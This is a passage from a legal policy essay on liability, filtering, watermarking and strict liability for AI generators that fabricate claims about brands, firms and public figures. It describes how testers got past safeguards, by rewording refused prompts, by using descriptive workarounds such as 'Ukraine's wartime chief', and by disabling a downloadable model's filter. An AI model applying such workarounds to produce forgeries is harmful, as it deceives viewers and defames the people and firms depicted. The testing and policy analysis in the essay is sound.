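Providers' own rules protect people better than they protect brands. When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in autumn 2025, it barred depictions of public figures who had not consented, and its general policies prohibited misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) also bans using OpenAI's products for large-scale campaign messages for or against a candidate. But a written rule is weak evidence of how a product behaves, since xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people when Grok began undressing them in images.

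Google's general policy prohibits "misinformation, misrepresentation, or misleading activities". But in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) found that Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, released in November 2025, had no stated rule against depicting public figures. They found no stated safeguard for companies and brands in either Nano Banana Pro or Sora 2. Restrictions also varied widely across services when researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked six generators to show fifteen well-known people at a protest (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025).

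Microsoft's temporary block on the word "Disney" in 2023 protected a brand, but crudely. A block on a word stops a parent who wants a birthday card as well as someone making a Holocaust poster, and a user may get around it by describing the studio without naming it. Rubinson and Chomnalez found a similar gap in Sora, which blocked requests naming Volodymyr Zelensky but produced a lookalike when they asked for "Ukraine's wartime chief". The same phrase failed five days later, so OpenAI may have closed the gap. Similar descriptions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk also failed.

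Chomnalez and Rubinson carried out the most useful test for brands. They chose 30 false claims that had spread in October and November 2025, five of them about major brands, and turned each into a short prompt. Nano Banana Pro made a convincing image for all 30 on the first attempt, including images with logos that illustrated false claims about Coca-Cola, Walmart and Hyundai.

One prompt included the claim that the chief executive of Cracker Barrel, a restaurant chain, had posted "MAGA doesn't have to eat here". The prompt did not name the executive, but the picture showed a social media handle made from her real name. This could matter under Section 230, because the model added a detail that made the forgery more believable.

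Tests of newer systems have mostly concerned elections and news outlets. The German fact-checking organization CORRECTIV asked four chatbots to present eight invented claims in images that imitated real news outlets' social media posts. Only Meta AI resisted, according to PCWPlus' *Egyetlen AI chatboton kívül egyiknek sincs különösebb problémája az álhírgyártással*. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest image generator illustrated false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases.

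| Test | System | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinson and Chomnalez, October 2025 | Sora 2 | Videos of 20 false claims | 16 produced |
| Chomnalez and Rubinson, December 2025 | Nano Banana Pro | Images of 30 false claims, five about brands | 30 produced |
| CORRECTIV, August 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI | Fake posts by real news outlets, with eight invented claims | Only Meta AI resisted |
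| NewsGuard, October 2026 | OpenAI's newest image generator | Images of false claims about midterm candidates | 80% produced |

These tests differ too much to show a trend. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) offer a better comparison in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, because in October they repeated their spring tests of six image generators. Only one company had made real safety improvements. In early December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false stories about European leaders.

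The evidence on consumer brands is thin because it comes from a handful of prompts in late 2025. NewsGuard also sells services that track false claims about brands, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, although anyone could repeat its tests. More importantly, the two NewsGuard tests from 2025 used only false claims, so a generator that refused every request would have received a perfect score.

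### What a filter blocks

A hosted service runs on the provider's own computers, so a filter can check the prompt before the model starts and the picture after it finishes. But even a good filter can block a great deal of lawful speech.

Suppose users send a generator 1,000,000 prompts about brands, and 1 percent of them, or 10,000, are harmful. The generator's filter catches 95 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the other 990,000.

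| | Harmful prompts | Lawful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9,500 | 19,800 |
| Allowed | 500 | 970,200 |

The filter stops most of the harm, but about two thirds of the prompts it blocks are lawful, because lawful prompts outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1 and even a small error rate affects many of them. If only one prompt in a thousand were harmful, the same filter would block about 21 lawful prompts for every harmful one.

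Parodists would probably suffer most, because their prompts resemble harmful ones. A request for a bank's logo on a birthday cake is easy to approve, while a request for a famous mascot at a massacre looks alarming whether or not the user is a satirist. Suppose that 20,000 of the lawful prompts ask for parodies, and that the filter blocks half of them along with 9,800, or about 1 percent, of the other 970,000 lawful prompts. The total blocked is still 19,800, so the provider could truthfully say that 98 percent of lawful prompts get through, even though it blocks half of the requests for parodies.

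A provider could protect parody better by filtering for realism as well as subject matter. It could allow the mascot as a cartoon but refuse a realistic video of vermin in a named restaurant's kitchen. This filter would roughly follow the legal distinction between jokes and false statements of fact. However, it would still block some realistic satire, such as the rats in chef's hats, and the provider could not tell from the prompt whether the user planned to present the result as real.

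The problem is also larger than the 500 harmful prompts that get through, because a refused user can try again. Sora initially refused nine of the 20 prompts in NewsGuard's test, but produced videos for five of those nine after the testers reworded them. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, about 14 percent of users would succeed within three attempts, and a single fake can reach millions of people.

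Filters are much less useful for models that people can download. The provider's filter is typically separate software, and a user who runs the model on their own computer can remove it. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, for example, came with a filter for sexual images that users could disable by editing a few lines of code.

Leaving harmful material out of the training data is more durable, but it would not solve this problem, because logos appear in many ordinary photographs and users can teach a downloaded model a missing logo with a few pictures. Strict rules for hosted services would therefore send some determined hoaxers to downloadable models, but the rules would still stop many casual users, who are unlikely to install a model for one joke.

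### Designing with reasonable care

A duty of reasonable care would require providers to use safeguards that are worth their cost, but not make them liable for every failure. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh suggests that claims over defective product design are a helpful analogy. Such claims often require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a program that checks whether a quotation exists before the user sees it.

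Walters had no evidence of a safer design, but comparing competing products could provide such evidence. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) asked three voice assistants to repeat false claims in realistic, radio-style audio. Gemini Live did so in 50 percent of cases and ChatGPT Voice in 45 percent, but Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time. The researchers found that access to accurate news can keep such systems from spreading falsehoods.

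That result suggests that a safer design was available. It would not prove negligence, because Alexa+ might also refuse many harmless requests. To decide which product was reasonable, a court would need to know how often each refuses lawful requests. For an image generator, the 19,800 lawful prompts in the example should count against stricter refusals, and the parodies among them deserve particular weight.

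Henderson and colleagues warn that liability depends heavily on a system's technical details. A legal rule also changes those details. If providers were liable for sentences their models compose but not for quotations, they would have a reason to quote more. That might reduce invented accusations, but it could lead to more copyright claims from the newspapers they quote.

The main objection is the cost of litigation. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh acknowledges that allowing any claims over AI output will lead to many more, sound or not. Judges and jurors would have to assess complicated testimony about software, and a small developer might settle a weak case because it could not afford a trial. But courts already assess the design of cars and drugs, and the difficulty has not led them to exempt manufacturers. In a review that Volokh quotes in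 *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Goldberg, an expert on tort law, finds Volokh's analysis largely persuasive but considers the prospects for liability "in some ways less grim".

Some legislators want the law to treat AI systems as products. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would do this and allow claims over defective design.

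A duty of reasonable care would help the regional firm even before it complained, if checking accusations against sources proved cheap and effective. It might also help the restaurant chain, since a provider can test how easily its video generator fakes an infestation under a famous logo. The little-known charity would benefit less, because a list of protected brands would probably omit it, and the forger could add its logo in an ordinary photo editor after the model had made the poster. A filter for racist slogans would help the charity more than any brand filter.

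### Marking everything as AI-made

A marking duty costs less per picture than careful review, but it also applies to innocent output. Its great advantage is that nobody has to decide whether a picture is false, harmful or funny. The European Union and California have adopted this approach, and their main rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act separates two duties, which DLA Piper (2026) calls marking and labelling. Providers must mark AI-made content by embedding a signal that software can detect, while the duty to label it, by openly telling viewers that AI made it, usually falls on whoever uses the system professionally. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

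The labelling duty covers deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video made or altered by AI that people could mistake for authentic. The definition includes places, objects and organizations as well as people, so the rat video qualifies. But private individuals who make deepfakes and post them on social media are exempt, so a hobbyist could post the rat video without labelling it. Someone who regularly earned money from such clips would have to label them. The exemption therefore covers many of the anonymous users who are hardest to sue.

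The mascot cartoon probably needs no label, because the labeling duty does not cover content that defies nature or physics, according to DLA Piper. Realistic satire needs only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. But the work must be "evidently" satirical, and Mondaq infers that any ambiguity would exclude it from this lighter rule.

The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, describes how providers can comply. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, lists the code's techniques. Providers attach digitally signed information about a file's origin and add an imperceptible watermark. They may also keep fingerprints or logs of their output to recognize a file even after someone has removed the marks. Several techniques are necessary because the attached information can disappear when someone copies or re-uploads a file, as Mondaq notes.

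By 18 November, 266 organizations had signed the code, according to the European Commission (2026). They included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Black Forest Labs, which offers image models for download.

The California AI Transparency Act applies to publicly accessible services with more than one million monthly visitors or users. These services must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio and give users the option of a visible one (Morgan Lewis, 2026). They must also offer a free detection tool. A hoaxer will decline the visible label. The act also does not cover text, so it would not apply to the false chatbot answer.

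California will extend its rules to websites that offer models for download, a category the National Law Review describes. From January 2027, these sites may not knowingly offer a generative system that lacks the required disclosures. But a user who downloads a model may still be able to remove the software that adds the disclosures.

Watermarks clearly help people who check whether a video is AI-made. In NewsGuard's test of three chatbots, Grok failed to identify 30 percent of watermarked Sora videos as AI-made, ChatGPT missed 7.5 percent, and Gemini recognized them all. All three did far worse without the watermark. Ordinary viewers may be less attentive. Rubinson and Chomnalez found three fake Sora videos of police pepper-spraying protesters that drew millions of views with the watermark still visible, and many viewers apparently believed them.

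The usual objection to marks, that liars will remove them, is largely true of visible labels. Fingerprints and logs are harder for a user to defeat because the provider keeps them. OpenAI told NewsGuard that its internal search tools could trace videos back to Sora with high accuracy. If the restaurant chain obtained a court order for the provider's records, it might learn which account made the rat video. This could be more useful to the chain than a label, though detailed logs also threaten the privacy of people who did nothing wrong.

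Another advantage of hidden marks over the disclaimers in California's election law is that they do not cover the screen or spoil a joke. Legislators could therefore require them for both parody and hoaxes without anyone having to tell the two apart. Marking would help the charity prove that its poster was a fake, if the mark survived. It would also help the politician show that the humiliating image was false, though it would not prevent the humiliation. It would do little for the regional firm, because the person asking already knew that the answer came from a chatbot.

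### Paying regardless of fault

Strict liability would make a provider pay for harmful falsehoods even if it had been careful. The provider earns money from the system and can spread the cost of errors across all its customers, while the regional firm has no control over the system and may lose its business. The firm would not need an expert to explain what the provider should have done. The provider would also have a reason to adopt improvements that no outsider knew were possible.

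Defamation law has long allowed people to recover for false statements that were not meant to refer to them. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), an English newspaper had published a humorous story about an invented character called Artemus Jones. A real barrister of that name sued, and the House of Lords upheld his award even though the writer said he had never heard of the barrister. A chatbot that invents a fraud case and attaches it to a real firm makes a similar mistake.

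Few people have argued for strict liability for AI-generated damage to reputations. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports it for some AI harms, but focuses on catastrophes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, for damage caused by defective software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But companies cannot claim under it, and it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for lost reputation.

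American courts would face a constitutional obstacle. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled that states may not impose liability without fault for defaming a private person, at least on matters of public concern.

Another objection is that a provider would pay the full cost of its false answers but receive only a small part of the benefit from its true ones. Suppose it earns one cent from each answer about a company, and one answer in 100,000 leads to a $5,000 payment. The payments would average five cents per answer, so the provider would stop answering such questions even if users found the answers worth far more than that. Accurate warnings about dishonest firms might be the first information to disappear.

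A cap on damages would reduce this effect. A better solution is to separate correction from compensation, as the Munich court did in its order against Google. A provider would have to correct a proven falsehood even if it had been careful, but would owe damages only if it had designed the system carelessly or ignored a complaint. For the regional firm, a quick correction may matter more than money, since most of its customers have not yet asked the chatbot about it.
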